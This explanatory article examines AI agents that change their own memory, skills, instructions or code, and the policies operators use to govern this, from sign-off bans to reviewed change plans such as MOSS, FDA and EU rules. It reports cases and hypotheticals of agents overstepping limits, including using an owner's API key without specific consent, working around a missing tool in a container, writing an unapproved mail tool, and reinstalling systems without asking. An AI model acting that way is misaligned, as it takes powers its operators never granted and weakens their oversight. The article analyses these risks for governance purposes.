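# When AI agents gain abilities nobody approved: why some operators forbid self-modification

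## What it means for an agent to gain an ability nobody approved

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools, so that it can take many steps towards a goal, such as reading a file, running a command and using the output to choose the next command. Its operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and is responsible for what it does. Operators choose the tools an agent starts with, but many agents can now add to them. They write new tools, save procedures for later use, edit their own instructions and, in some set-ups, retrain the model they run on. Some operators forbid such changes unless a person approves each one. Others allow them after a review, and some welcome abilities they never planned. To judge between these policies, one has to know what counts as a new ability, and a small episode from late 2025 shows how many different things that phrase can cover.

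### The voice message

The developer Peter Steinberger wrote the first version of OpenClaw in about an hour in November 2025. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. The prototype did little more than pass WhatsApp messages to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and send back the text of its replies. Steinberger added support for images in a few more hours. He then used the assistant constantly on a trip to Marrakesh, and at one point sent it a voice message without thinking. He had written no code to handle audio, but the typing indicator appeared and the assistant answered about ten seconds later.

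Steinberger asked the agent how it had done that, and he repeats its explanation in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*. The message had arrived as a file with no extension. The agent read the file's header, the opening bytes that identify a format, and found that it was Opus, a type of compressed audio. It converted the file with ffmpeg, a conversion program already on the machine. It then looked for Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition software, and found no copy, but it did find a key to OpenAI's online service. It used curl, a standard program for sending data over the internet, to submit the recording to OpenAI, which returned the text. In another interview, OpenClaw Tutorials' *OpenClaw Interview (English transcript, verbatim)*, Steinberger adds that downloading Whisper would have taken several minutes, and he credits the agent with choosing the faster way.

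Every version of the story relies on the agent's report and its owner's memory, and language models sometimes give neat explanations of steps they never took. But the agent replied sensibly to a recording, which limits the doubt. Something must have transcribed the recording, and Steinberger had built nothing that could.

The agent was partly using an ability already latent in the model. The model had learned in training that a file's header reveals its format and that OpenAI offers transcription, and Steinberger did not teach the agent either fact. His explanation is that a model trained to be very good at coding becomes good at solving problems in general.

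Another part was a new combination of tools already present. Ffmpeg and curl were on the machine for other purposes, and the agent could already run any command.

Unlike knowledge or a program, the key lets whoever holds it run up charges on Steinberger's account and send data to OpenAI in his name. Nobody had assigned it to transcribing voice messages. When Steinberger tells the story, some listeners object that the agent used his key without permission. He rejects this in an interview with OpenAI, which Wallstreetcn's *The Father of OpenClaw* (2026) gives in translation. He says he had put the key among the machine's environment variables, settings that any program running there can read, so that the bot could use it. Stellar Moments' *Peter Steinberger* (2026), a summary of the same conversation, gives his conclusion as "Of course it should access my OpenAI key."

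That shows the key was not off limits, but not that he had agreed to this particular use. The agent sent a private recording to a second AI company, when he had built the relay on another company's product. He was delighted, and according to Fortune (2026), such moments of unprogrammed problem-solving kept him working on the project. A law firm would probably react differently if its assistant did the same with a client's voicemail.

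### Permission and technical ability

The dispute over the key is about permission, meaning what the operator has authorised an agent to do, as distinct from what the agent is technically able to do. An agent can easily be able to do more than it is authorised to do. *Agent workspace*, a page of OpenClaw's current documentation, warns that the agent's workspace folder is only the place where it works by default, not a hard sandbox (a sealed area that a program cannot leave). Unless the operator switches sandboxing on, the agent can reach files elsewhere on the computer by giving their full path. The page also explains that the notes about tools in the agent's instruction file are guidance and don't control which tools are available, so an agent told to "use only these" can still be able to use the rest.

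An out-of-authorization action falls outside the scope the user granted, whether or not it does harm. The voice message is hard to classify by that definition because Steinberger never defined a scope. He didn't need to, because he was the builder, the operator and the user, and could decide afterward that he liked what he saw. In a company, one employee may have left the key on the server, a different team may run the agent, and a customer may send the message. Each can reasonably suppose that somebody else has set the limits.

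### The parts of an agent, and the rule by which they change

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, describe an agent as a model and the software around it. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it acquired in training. The software consists of the agent's instructions, memory, tools, and the control logic that runs its loop. They call this software the scaffold, and many developers call it the harness. The model by itself is stateless, meaning it keeps nothing from one call to the next, so anything that carries over between tasks must be stored in the weights or the harness.

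They also separate this lasting configuration from the execution state, which is the plans and working notes that accumulate during a task and normally disappear when it ends. In this debate, self-modification means a lasting change that an agent makes to its own weights, memory, skills, tools, instructions or code. Working out how to decode a file halfway through a task does not qualify. In Steinberger's telling, the agent saved nothing, so it would have had to start from the file header again if given the same puzzle in a fresh session. The most famous example of an OpenClaw agent exceeding its design was therefore not self-modification, and an agent unable to change itself could have done the same.

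For the lasting kind of change there is a compact formula, which Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use to define agents that evolve:

θ' = f(θ, τ, r)

The Greek letter θ (theta) stands for the parts of the agent that can change, which Shao and colleagues list as the model, the memory, the tools and the workflow (the order and arrangement of the steps). The trajectory, τ (tau), is a complete record of one task, from the starting situation through each action and the situation that resulted. The feedback on how the task went, r, may come from the environment, as when a program passes its tests, or from the agent's own critique of its work. The function f uses all this to update the agent, and θ' is the updated agent. That agent then takes on the next task, so the changes accumulate.

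In the same formalism, the designer aims to find the f that yields the highest total utility over a series of tasks, where utility usually measures performance. This objective does not include permission, so an update that raises performance by widening the agent's reach counts as much as one that raises it by sharpening its reasoning, unless someone builds in a distinction. Since r can be the agent's own verdict, the loop can also run without human involvement. Shao and colleagues coined the word "misevolution" for self-modification that unintentionally makes an agent less safe. In one of their examples, a customer-service agent's memory links refunds with good ratings, and the agent starts to offer refunds that customers never asked for.

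The formula also helps define three terms on which the policies depend. In a frozen system, the parts that determine behaviour cannot change between approvals, so θ' equals θ until somebody approves a new version. A gate is a check inside f that a proposed change must pass before the system keeps it. The check can be a test suite, a second model or a human reviewer. Sign-off is a person's explicit approval of a change or action before it takes effect.

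### Which changes last

The deepest layer is the weights. Absolute-Zero, one of the systems that Shao and colleagues examined, is a single model that alternates between inventing coding problems and solving them, and training adjusts its weights according to the results. These changes carry over to every later task, including those unrelated to code, and nobody can remove them by deleting a line from a file. Ren and colleagues describe updates to the weights as slow, expensive and global in effect, while changes to the harness are typically faster and easier to reverse.

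Memory is the most ordinary layer. OpenClaw's developers instruct the agent to write down decisions, preferences, constraints and unfinished business, and to read its long-term memory file and the notes from today and yesterday at the start of each session. A user who mentions once that she dislikes long emails may get short ones from then on. This is mostly harmless, but a note recording where a working key is kept would extend an agent's reach about as much as a new tool would.

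A skill is a saved procedure that an agent can find and follow in later tasks. In Hermes Agent, made by the AI company Nous Research, a skill is a text document that describes when to use it, the steps, the known pitfalls and how to verify the result. According to Nous Research, the agent may offer to save its approach after it has solved a complex problem. If Steinberger's prototype had worked this way, it could have saved the route through the OpenAI key as a standing routine after the first voice message. Nous Research's *Skills System* adds that the agent can modify or delete any skill, and that it can also edit skills in shared folders outside its own directory if it has write access. Ren and colleagues point out that some skills act on the agent itself, for instance by writing a new tool or rewriting a prompt. Since the agent stores these skills like any others, it can revise the procedure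 it uses to revise itself.

Instructions are plain text too. Every OpenClaw session loads a file named SOUL.md, which sets the agent's persona, tone and boundaries. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* ends with a line addressed to the agent, "This file is yours to evolve." The same file contains the rule against leaking private information. An agent that edits it is therefore editing the document that contains its own limits, and the changes apply to every later session.

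The last layer is the harness code. For a long time, users could install OpenClaw only by copying its source code to their own machines and building it there, and Steinberger made sure that the agent had access to that code and to the documentation. A user who disliked some feature could say so, and the agent would rewrite the program it was running in. Steinberger had used it this way himself during development, asking the agent which tools it could see and telling it to read the source and find the fault. He is openly proud of this self-modifying software, though he told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he had hardly planned it. Even a small change to the harness can have wide effects, because the code that runs the loop often also enforces the gates on the other layers.

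Products differ in how much control they give people over an agent's changes to itself. Under the SOUL.md template, the agent is supposed to tell the user if it changes the file, but it may do so only after making the change. Hermes has an approval gate for skills its agent writes, but the gate applies only if the operator has switched it on. At the software company Conduction, an agent can propose a change to its own skill based on what it learned in a run, but the change remains a draft unless a person approves it.

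### Surprising results and surprising means

For an operator, an emergent capability is an ability they neither built nor foresaw, whether it was latent in the model or the agent acquired it in use. Researchers dispute whether abilities in language models really emerge or only seem to, but this definition applies either way because it depends on what a particular operator built and expected. Transcription was emergent for Steinberger, for example, but would not have been for an operator who had set it up.

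An agent can surprise its operator without gaining an ability. Steinberger once put his bot in a public chat server, shut it down for the night, and woke to find that it had answered some 800 messages. He had forgotten that he had set up a background service to restart the program within seconds if it was killed.

Freezing an agent does not rule out emergent capabilities either. Ren and colleagues note that when an agent adapts only within a task, its capabilities stay within the bounds of its initial setup. But nobody has a list of what lies within those bounds, so an agent can show an unexpected ability without leaving them, as Steinberger's prototype did.

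More of the later disagreement depends on the difference between a surprising result, which is an answer the operator did not expect, and surprising means, which are a route or resource the operator did not expect. Months before OpenClaw, Steinberger loaded his WhatsApp messages into a model and asked what made a certain friendship meaningful. The replies moved his friends to tears. He had chosen the data and asked the question himself, so only the answer was unexpected. With the voice message, the reply about a restaurant was what he wanted, and only the agent's method was unexpected.

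A clearer case of an agent using surprising means came later, when Steinberger moved the agent into a container, an isolated environment with almost no programs. According to Stellar Moments, curl was missing, so the agent used a C compiler to build a crude version. If the container was there to protect Steinberger's files, the agent respected its purpose, but if he had left curl out to keep the agent off the network, the agent bypassed his restriction.

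The two kinds can also occur together. A friend of Steinberger's asked OpenClaw to look through his computer and write a narrative of his past year, and the agent drew on audio recordings that the friend had made every Sunday and since forgotten. Both the recordings and the story were unexpected. Some surprising means are also unauthorised, but this one was not, because the request covered the whole computer.

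The distinction matters in practice because it affects where an operator has to look for problems. An operator can spot a strange result in the output and discard it, but an agent can use strange means without leaving any trace there. The restaurant reply would have read the same whether the agent had used a local program, Steinberger's key or somebody else's. Steinberger found out which only because he was curious enough to ask, and by then the recording had already gone to OpenAI.

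### Why the question became practical in 2026

Programs that rewrite themselves are an old idea, and Ren and colleagues trace their history in detail. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO could modify its own problem-solving rules, but it relied heavily on its user to judge the output and remove unproductive rules. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected future reward. Today's agents are under neither constraint unless an operator imposes one. An agent built on a language model can change how its next session runs by writing a paragraph of English into a file, whereas earlier systems had to search through low-level code or raw weights for a change that helped.

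People also use these agents for everyday tasks. Ren and colleagues see self-improving agents moving from research prototypes to deployed systems. By February 2026, OpenClaw had more than 175,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, where programmers star projects that interest them. Fortune (2026) reported that month that people were using it to clear inboxes, reserve tables and check in for flights. The agents in Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, an account of one research group's deployment, install the tools they need, fix the bugs they run into and document what they learn. Nous Research advertises *Hermes Agent* as a product that "gets more capable the longer it runs".

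An operator who approves a self-modifying agent in January will be responsible in June for one with different skills and memories, and possibly different code. Some operators fear that such changes will eventually lead to loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. These operators require a person to approve each change before it takes effect.

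## The case for forbidding agents to change themselves

Operators who insist on sign-off do not have to believe that self-modification usually goes badly. Their argument concerns who decides what an agent can do, and it would apply even if most changes were improvements. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An operator approves an agent as its makers described and tested it.
2. The operator chooses the agent's permissions and monitoring to fit that description.
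3. When the agent gives itself a new skill, tool or permission, the description stops being true.
4. Therefore, unless the operator approves the change, the agent now sets its own reach and the operator does not.

Suppose a company deploys an agent to prepare pay reports for its personnel department. The agent can read every employee's file and save reports in a shared folder, but it has no tool for sending messages. The security team approves this access only because the agent cannot send the files anywhere, and sets up monitoring that records which files the agent opens. The department keeps asking the agent to circulate the reports. Eventually the agent writes a small program that sends messages through the office mail server, which accepts mail from any machine in the building, and saves the program as a skill.

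Reading private files and sending messages are each acceptable alone, but an agent that can do both can send anyone's salary to anyone outside the company. The security team never decided to allow that. Its decision about the files depended on the agent being unable to send messages, and it still monitors the files but not the mail. The agent may only ever use the skill for reports, but the team can't confirm that from anything it has reviewed.

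### Which premise each opponent rejects

Operators who allow changes after a review reject the third premise. They think a description can cover future changes as well as present abilities. The company could have approved an agent that may write new reporting tools as long as they pass certain tests and send nothing outside the building. The description would still be true if the agent added such a tool. Medical-device regulators and the EU's AI rules allow planned changes on similar grounds.

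Operators who welcome surprises reject the first premise. Steinberger had almost no description of his prototype to approve, and he learned what it could do by using it. People who want a general assistant often want it for tasks they could not have listed in advance.

Critics who think the ban targets the wrong thing reject the second premise. They would say the security team should never have relied on the agent's lack of a mail tool. If the mail server had refused messages from the agent's account, the agent could have written mail programs without gaining any new access.

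This last objection weakens the example most, since a competent security team would probably have closed the mail server. Defenders of the ban can reply that a team closes only the routes it has thought of. An agent's lack of some ability is a poor safeguard on its own, but it is useful when another safeguard has a gap.

Even a frozen agent can surprise its operator, as Steinberger's did, because freezing an agent does not make its description complete. Operators who forbid self-modification can reply that freezing makes an agent's track record more useful. If an agent has run for six months without trouble and nothing in it has changed, those months are evidence about how it will behave tomorrow, whereas if it has rewritten its skills forty times, much of that evidence is about earlier versions.

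Responsibility for harm gives operators another reason to want sign-off. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues imagine a user who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. Each party can blame the others, because the company that developed the model could have made it more reliable, the company that deployed the assistant could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have kept purchasing authority. Shavit and colleagues argue that at least one person or legal entity must be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, and that agreed standards of good practice would help identify who fell short.

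Self-modification makes it harder to settle who is responsible for harm. The developer tested one version and the deployer configured it, but a later version that neither has seen causes the harm. A sign-off rule attaches a person's name to each change. A deployer could also settle responsibility by accepting liability in advance for whatever its agent becomes. Shavit and colleagues do not propose a ban on self-modification.

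### What three new tools add

The pay-report agent became dangerous through a combination of tools, and the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of tools. A set of n tools contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten tools make 45 pairs. If the agent writes three more tools, there are 78 pairs, and 30 of the 33 new ones join a new tool to an old one. A reviewer could inspect and approve each new tool separately without considering any of the new pairs.

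Adding the same number of tools also creates more work when the agent already has many. For an agent that starts with 100 tools, adding three creates 303 new pairs.

Some dangers need more than two tools. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, warn that operations that seem safe individually can combine in harmful ways. They also describe hijacking, in which a malicious outsider instructs an agent to pass on confidential information. If the pay-report agent could read incoming email as well as read files and send messages, an outsider could email it and ask for the salaries. The attack needs all three tools, because the agent must receive the request, read the salaries and send them. Going from ten tools to thirteen raises the number of possible sets of three from 120 to 286.

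These numbers exaggerate the reviewer's task in one respect, because most combinations, such as a calendar and a calculator, are harmless. A reviewer could label each tool by what it does, such as reading secrets, accepting text from strangers or sending data out, and then check whether a new tool completes a dangerous set. That is much less work than 33 separate reviews, which supports operators who want to allow changes after a check. But someone still has to label the tools, and a reviewer can't label tools that an agent adds without telling anyone.

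The arithmetic also holds only if tools are separate things with known limits. That is roughly true of an agent with ten narrow functions, but much less true of OpenClaw, which can run any command on its owner's computer. It transcribed Steinberger's voice message without any new tool. For an agent that general, a newly saved script may add convenience but no power. The combinations argument is therefore strongest for narrow agents, whose operators still have a short and accurate list of what the agents can do.

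### How far the public prohibitions reach

Several well-known statements appear to support a ban on self-modification. Their wording matters, because each of them covers something different.

Mitchell and colleagues, all from the AI company Hugging Face, rank agents on a five-level scale. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on how the program runs. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a person has written. At the third, it chooses which functions to call and with what inputs, and at the fourth it also decides whether to continue and what to do next. Through the fourth level, a person still determines which functions exist. At the fifth, the model creates and runs new code, and Mitchell and colleagues classify the system alone as being in control.

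Their boundary is close to the one in the argument for sign-off, since the operator loses control when the agent can give itself new abilities. They defend it on security grounds. At the first four levels, developers control the code the agent can use and can, for instance, block communication with third parties. An agent that writes and runs new code can open security breaches its developers did not foresee. They also argue that guardrails cover only what people designed them to cover, while the agent can keep creating processes outside that scope.

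Their objection is narrower than the title suggests. They oppose systems capable of "writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints", but accept semi-autonomous systems over which people keep some control. A coding agent in a sealed container might therefore be allowed, although the scale itself mentions no such exception. Their prohibition would miss much of what counts as self-modification, because an agent that rewrites its memory or its instructions in plain English writes no code. It could also cover an agent that writes a script, runs it once and deletes it, even though this changes nothing lasting.

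The evidence for this position is mostly conceptual. Mitchell and colleagues collected product descriptions, industry surveys and earlier research, and considered how greater autonomy would affect fourteen values, including safety, privacy and efficiency. They did not measure how often agents that write code cause harm. Their historical example is a Cold War false alarm in which computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and people discovered the error by comparing warning systems. This is a good reason to keep a person able to overrule a machine, but the computers had not modified themselves, so forbidding self-modification would not have prevented the alarm. In February 2025, Mitchell and colleagues also found no clear benefit in full autonomy, which is hard to reconcile with how many people have since chosen to run agents like OpenClaw.

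Mustafa Suleyman (2025) argues for containment in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, which announced the superintelligence team he was to lead at Microsoft AI. He uses "containing" a system to mean securing and controlling it, and "aligning" it to mean making it care enough about people not to harm them. He argues that a superintelligence able to improve itself would need both "not just once, but constantly, in perpetuity". This is his main contribution to the argument for sign-off, because no approval stays valid for long if the system keeps changing. He adds that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how one could guarantee such a system's safety.

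Suleyman's alternative is a set of systems for particular fields, such as medicine, with real restrictions on their autonomy. This is a design aim for his own team. He does not prohibit self-modification or say who could authorise it, and the danger he describes comes from systems far more capable than an assistant that saves a skill. He also wants everyone to have an AI companion that adapts to its user's life. A strict ban would make that difficult, because a companion can hardly adapt without lasting changes to its memory. He concedes that less safe systems may be able to develop faster and operate more freely, so an operator that froze its agents alone could fall behind its competitors.

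The clearest prohibition comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the IDAIS meeting in Beijing that March, says that AI systems must not be able to copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*.

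The signatories want AI systems to be unable to improve themselves without human approval and assistance. An operator who merely tells an agent to leave its files alone has not met this requirement, and a single click on "accept" would arguably not count as assistance. The prohibition also covers creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability, so an agent could not get around it by building a successor.

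What counts as improvement is less clear. Read literally, the sentence covers a Hermes agent that saves a better way to format a spreadsheet, but the signatories were writing about catastrophic and even existential risks and probably had larger changes in mind. A separate red line prohibits actions that "unduly increase" a system's power and influence. That comes closer to covering an agent that acquires a key or a permission, but the statement doesn't specify who decides what is undue.

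IDAIS wants governments to enforce the red lines through registration of large models and conditions on market access, and it wants developers to be responsible for showing that their systems will not cross them. The statement has no legal force. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that senior Chinese officials expressed enthusiasm when the scientists presented the statement to them the next day.

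The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, has many more supporters but a weaker commitment on this point. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 recipients of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. They ask governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026, but the text they signed does not mention self-improvement. The organisers give examples of possible red lines on the campaign's web page, titled *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, and one would prohibit developing or deploying systems capable of "significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization".

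The organisers say that the campaign endorses no specific red line and that their answers may not reflect every signatory's view. They also credit this example to a consensus of Chinese and American scientists, and they list the IDAIS statement among their precedents. The call therefore shouldn't be counted as 300 more endorsements of a ban on self-modification. The word "significantly" does improve on the earlier statement, because it would allow the spreadsheet skill, but operators could still disagree about which changes are significant.

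OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer are among the signatories, but their signatures do not bind either company to this red line. The organisers see the beginnings of red lines in the companies' own safety frameworks. They quote a rule from OpenAI's framework that requires the company to halt development of a model above a critical level of ability in cyberattacks until it has specified adequate safeguards. This rule restricts what OpenAI may build, and OpenAI itself specifies the safeguards that would lift the restriction. The rule does not cover whether an operator should let an agent save a new skill.

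### The freeze in aviation

In civil aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in March 2024 for companies seeking approval of machine-learning systems in safety-related uses. The guidance, the second issue of EASA's concept paper on AI, covers only models that are "frozen" at the time of approval. It excludes online learning, in which a model continues to adjust while in service.

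The approval process follows reasoning similar to the first two premises of the argument for sign-off. An applicant has to describe who will use the system, for which tasks and under what operating conditions, and how the person and the machine will divide the work. The operating conditions then guide the choice of training data and the monitoring of data in service. If the model kept learning in flight, this evidence would no longer describe the model on the aircraft.

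EASA does allow some flexibility. It distinguishes the full set of tasks a system may ever perform from the tasks it is performing at a given moment. A system that manages altitude might have access only to the flaps, the thrust and the autopilot's reference altitude. It might use most of these during the climb and only adjust speed in cruise. In the most collaborative type of system in the guidance, the pilot and the system can reassign tasks between them in real time, but the full set stays fixed. The same distinction would be useful for office agents, since the pay-report agent that wrote itself a mail program was adding to its full set of tasks.

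EASA plans at first to refuse even frozen machine learning models in components at the highest levels of safety criticality, because experience is limited and it does not yet have accepted ways to meet some of the hardest requirements.

Its first proposed rules on AI, published in November 2025, keep the restriction on learning. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, the agency explains that online learning during operations "is not permitted in certified environments". Models can still learn offline, and a new version can enter service through a controlled and documented change process. The agency wants any adaptation to happen within an auditable framework. In air traffic management, the service provider runs the change process and the competent authority approves the complete change, so the system cannot lift the restriction itself.

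The proposal is not yet law. EASA presents it as a response to the EU's AI Act, and public comments closed in March 2026. As of September, the agency had not yet published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA (2026) has also released a draft third issue of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, and to operations with no human user present. Neither extension requires a model to change in service, because a model can train in a simulator and then stay fixed, and a fixed system can operate without a human user present. Aviation shows that an operator can decide separately how much an agent may do alone and whether it may change, whereas Mitchell and colleagues place writing new code at the top of a single scale of autonomy.

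EASA's reasons also reveal a weakness in the first premise. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) notes that a learned system's behaviour may be difficult to describe fully through requirements, and may be sensitive to model updates and changes in its operating context. If requirements can't fully describe the behaviour, the approved description was incomplete from the start. EASA treats this as a reason for more evidence and closer monitoring, and an operator could do the same. Operators who can deduce little about a system from its design have to rely more on tests of the exact version in use.

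How well this applies to AI agents depends on the work. An aircraft system has a narrow task that stays the same for years, and its failure can kill people, so the expense of approving each version is easy to justify. An office assistant may have a new task every hour. EASA's freeze also applies to the trained model, whereas most self-modification by today's agents happens in the memory, skills and instructions around it. Aviation shows that a strict sign-off rule can work for stable and dangerous tasks, but it gives much less support for applying the same rule to an agent that sorts email.

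### Keeping an office agent frozen

An operator who still wants a freeze has to enforce it, and telling the agent not to change itself is a weak method. In *Why Agentic AI Needs Boundaries Before Freedom*, a 2026 post from the United Nations University's institute in Macau, Jia An Liu describes a hypothetical agent asked to find an old email. The search fails, so the agent tries a script, which produces an error. It edits the script and finds that a program is missing. It installs the program, which conflicts with something else, so it alters another part of the system. Eventually it may conclude that only a complete reinstallation will help, and begin one without asking.

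Each step is a reasonable response to the one before. But the installed program and altered settings remain after the task ends, so the agent has modified itself several times while carrying out a harmless request. Liu argues that over a long chain of actions, an agent can give less weight to an instruction to ask for approval, or put solving the problem ahead of it. The post therefore recommends isolated environments, explicit permissions and the least access necessary. Liu prefers to have software block high-risk actions until somebody approves them, rather than rely on a prompt that tells the model to seek permission.

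Liu does not call for a ban on self-modification, and an agent could keep notes or improve its skills within these limits, but the advice shows what a ban would need. OpenClaw's template puts the agent's boundaries in a file that the agent may edit, so the agent could remove a rule against self-modification written there. A ban would be firmer if the agent ran under an account that could not write to its instructions, skills or harness code, so that only a person using a different account could change them. Conduction comes close to this for skills by holding drafts until a person approves them.

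Memory is the hardest part of an agent to freeze, because users want to change it more than any other layer and most of what the agent writes there is trivial. But a strict freeze has to include memory, because an agent that can still write notes could record where to find a working key. Either someone approves every note, or the assistant forgets from one day to the next what its user prefers, such as short emails over long ones.

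## The case for allowing changes that pass a review

An operator who thinks a strict freeze gives up too much can let the agent change itself but control which changes it keeps. Such operators accept an agent drafting a new tool, testing it in a sealed container and discarding it, because none of that affects the next task. They apply their control when the system saves the draft.

Supporters of allowing reviewed changes argue that change is useful because most deployed agents do not learn from their mistakes, as Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MOSS*, so the same failure recurs until a developer releases a fix. They also expect agents to change regardless of what the operator wants, because the model's supplier will replace it with a newer one and users will ask for new features. An operator who forbids self-modification still needs some way to approve these changes, and could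 put the agent's own proposals through the same process.

### From proposal to rollback

MOSS is a working example of such a process. Cai and colleagues built it to let an agent such as OpenClaw rewrite its own harness code. It takes each change through seven steps:

1. **Propose.** MOSS scans recent conversations for poor answers, and the user can flag others. Once it has a batch of them, an outside coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex diagnoses the fault and plans a fix. A separate run of the coding agent reviews the plan before any code exists.
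2. **Isolate.** The coding agent writes the change and another run reviews it. MOSS then builds a candidate version in temporary containers that have no access to the user's data or the live agent's network.
3. **Test.** The candidate attempts the failed tasks several times, and a model grades the results against the old ones. If they are better but still not good enough, the process starts another round.
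4. **Approve.** MOSS informs the user that a candidate is ready and waits. The user can read the plan, the code changes and the scores.
5. **Deploy.** A supervising program outside the agent's container swaps the old version for the new one and keeps the user's conversations, memories and passwords.
6. **Watch.** For 90 seconds, the supervisor checks every five seconds that the new version is running and responding. Three good checks in a row make the swap permanent.
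7. **Roll back.** Otherwise, the supervisor restores the last version that worked. It keeps a separate record of which version that was, so a faulty swap request cannot mislead it.

Cai and colleagues tried this on four office tasks, such as working out which support tickets had missed their deadlines. OpenClaw's average score rose from 0.25 to 0.61 out of 1 after one round. The agent had been bundling several lookups into one command, and the harness passed on merged results that were hard to tell apart. The fix, 177 new lines of code, blocks such commands, which pushes the agent to look things up separately.

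This is good evidence that the process can repair a known fault, but weaker evidence about how well its gates work. Cai and colleagues measured the gain on the same four tasks that MOSS had set out to fix, so damage elsewhere would not have shown up in the scores. They also made approval automatic so that the evaluation could finish. In normal use, the user typically tells the agent they approve, and the agent runs the command that installs its replacement. An operator would do better to collect approvals through a channel that the agent cannot use.

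The last two steps also have limits. A version that ran smoothly while emailing salaries to strangers would pass every health check. Restoring the old code would leave the agent's memory unchanged, including anything the faulty version had written there.

### Approving changes before anyone makes them

MOSS requests approval once a change exists. Regulators have found a way to review and approve a type of change before anyone makes it.

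In the United States, the maker of a medical device that uses AI can submit a predetermined change control plan with its first application to sell the device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those modifications without a new application for each one. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024), a law firm's summary of an earlier version of the guidance, notes that such plans may particularly suit devices designed to evolve.

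Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans, and expects hospitals to buy new models of scanner. In its plan, the company could describe how it will retrain the software on images from each new model, including how many images it will collect and how accurate the retrained version must be. It would also assess the risks, such as the software getting worse at reading images from older scanners. The company could then release a retrained version that met these conditions. The plan would not cover a version that also looked for tumours, because it didn't mention them. The guidance also explains when a modification still requires a new application, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

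An operator could likewise approve new report formats for the pay-report agent in advance. A plan such as "The agent may learn new skills" would not work, because a reviewer would have nothing to assess.

The EU's AI Act contains a similar exception for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. These systems must pass a conformity assessment before they go on the market, and a "substantial modification" makes them legally new, so they need another assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), published by CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains that a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

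The Act explicitly allows for systems that keep learning after release. Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, the effects of such learning do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and the conformity assessment covered them. CERRE adds that the provider must document these changes and that they must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

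CERRE tests the definition on an invented retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's personnel department starts using it to judge promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. This is probably a substantial modification, so the retailer would take on the legal duties of a provider. Other changes are harder to classify, such as retraining the tool on the past year's applications, which could shift its results for different demographic groups, or adjusting the scoring through the vendor's settings page.

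The provider decides how broadly to write the first assessment, and CERRE describes this as a strategic choice. For a self-modifying agent, a narrow plan requires a new assessment whenever the agent learns something unexpected, but a broad one may authorise changes that nobody has really considered.

A change can stay within its plan and still cause harm. In a second invented case, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of surgery and another to monitor patients afterward. The monitoring system sets its alarms according to the first system's risk ratings. The maker of the first system releases an update that is within its plan and improves accuracy for elderly patients. The update slightly changes what the ratings mean, so the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the monitoring system. As with combinations of tools, a reviewer who looks at each part separately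 will miss this.

The Act also has a gap when it comes to agents. Under the Act, anyone who makes an ordinary system high-risk by changing its purpose becomes its provider. CERRE points out that a general-purpose agent might drift into high-risk work that nobody deployed it for, and that the rule is poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from the system's own behaviour. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

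None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. A system already in use by then comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. An operator with an older hiring agent will have a legal reason to keep track of the agent's self-modifications, because a large enough change could bring the whole system under the Act.

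### The two-gate rule

Neither legal model specifies how much better a new version must perform before anyone should believe it is better. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, answer that question for a simplified learner. They worry about a learner that keeps editing itself until it does well on the tests it can see. A coding agent might add templates, then a planner, then a new way of choosing its own edits. Each addition raises its score, but eventually the agent has so much freedom to fit the tests that a high score means little.

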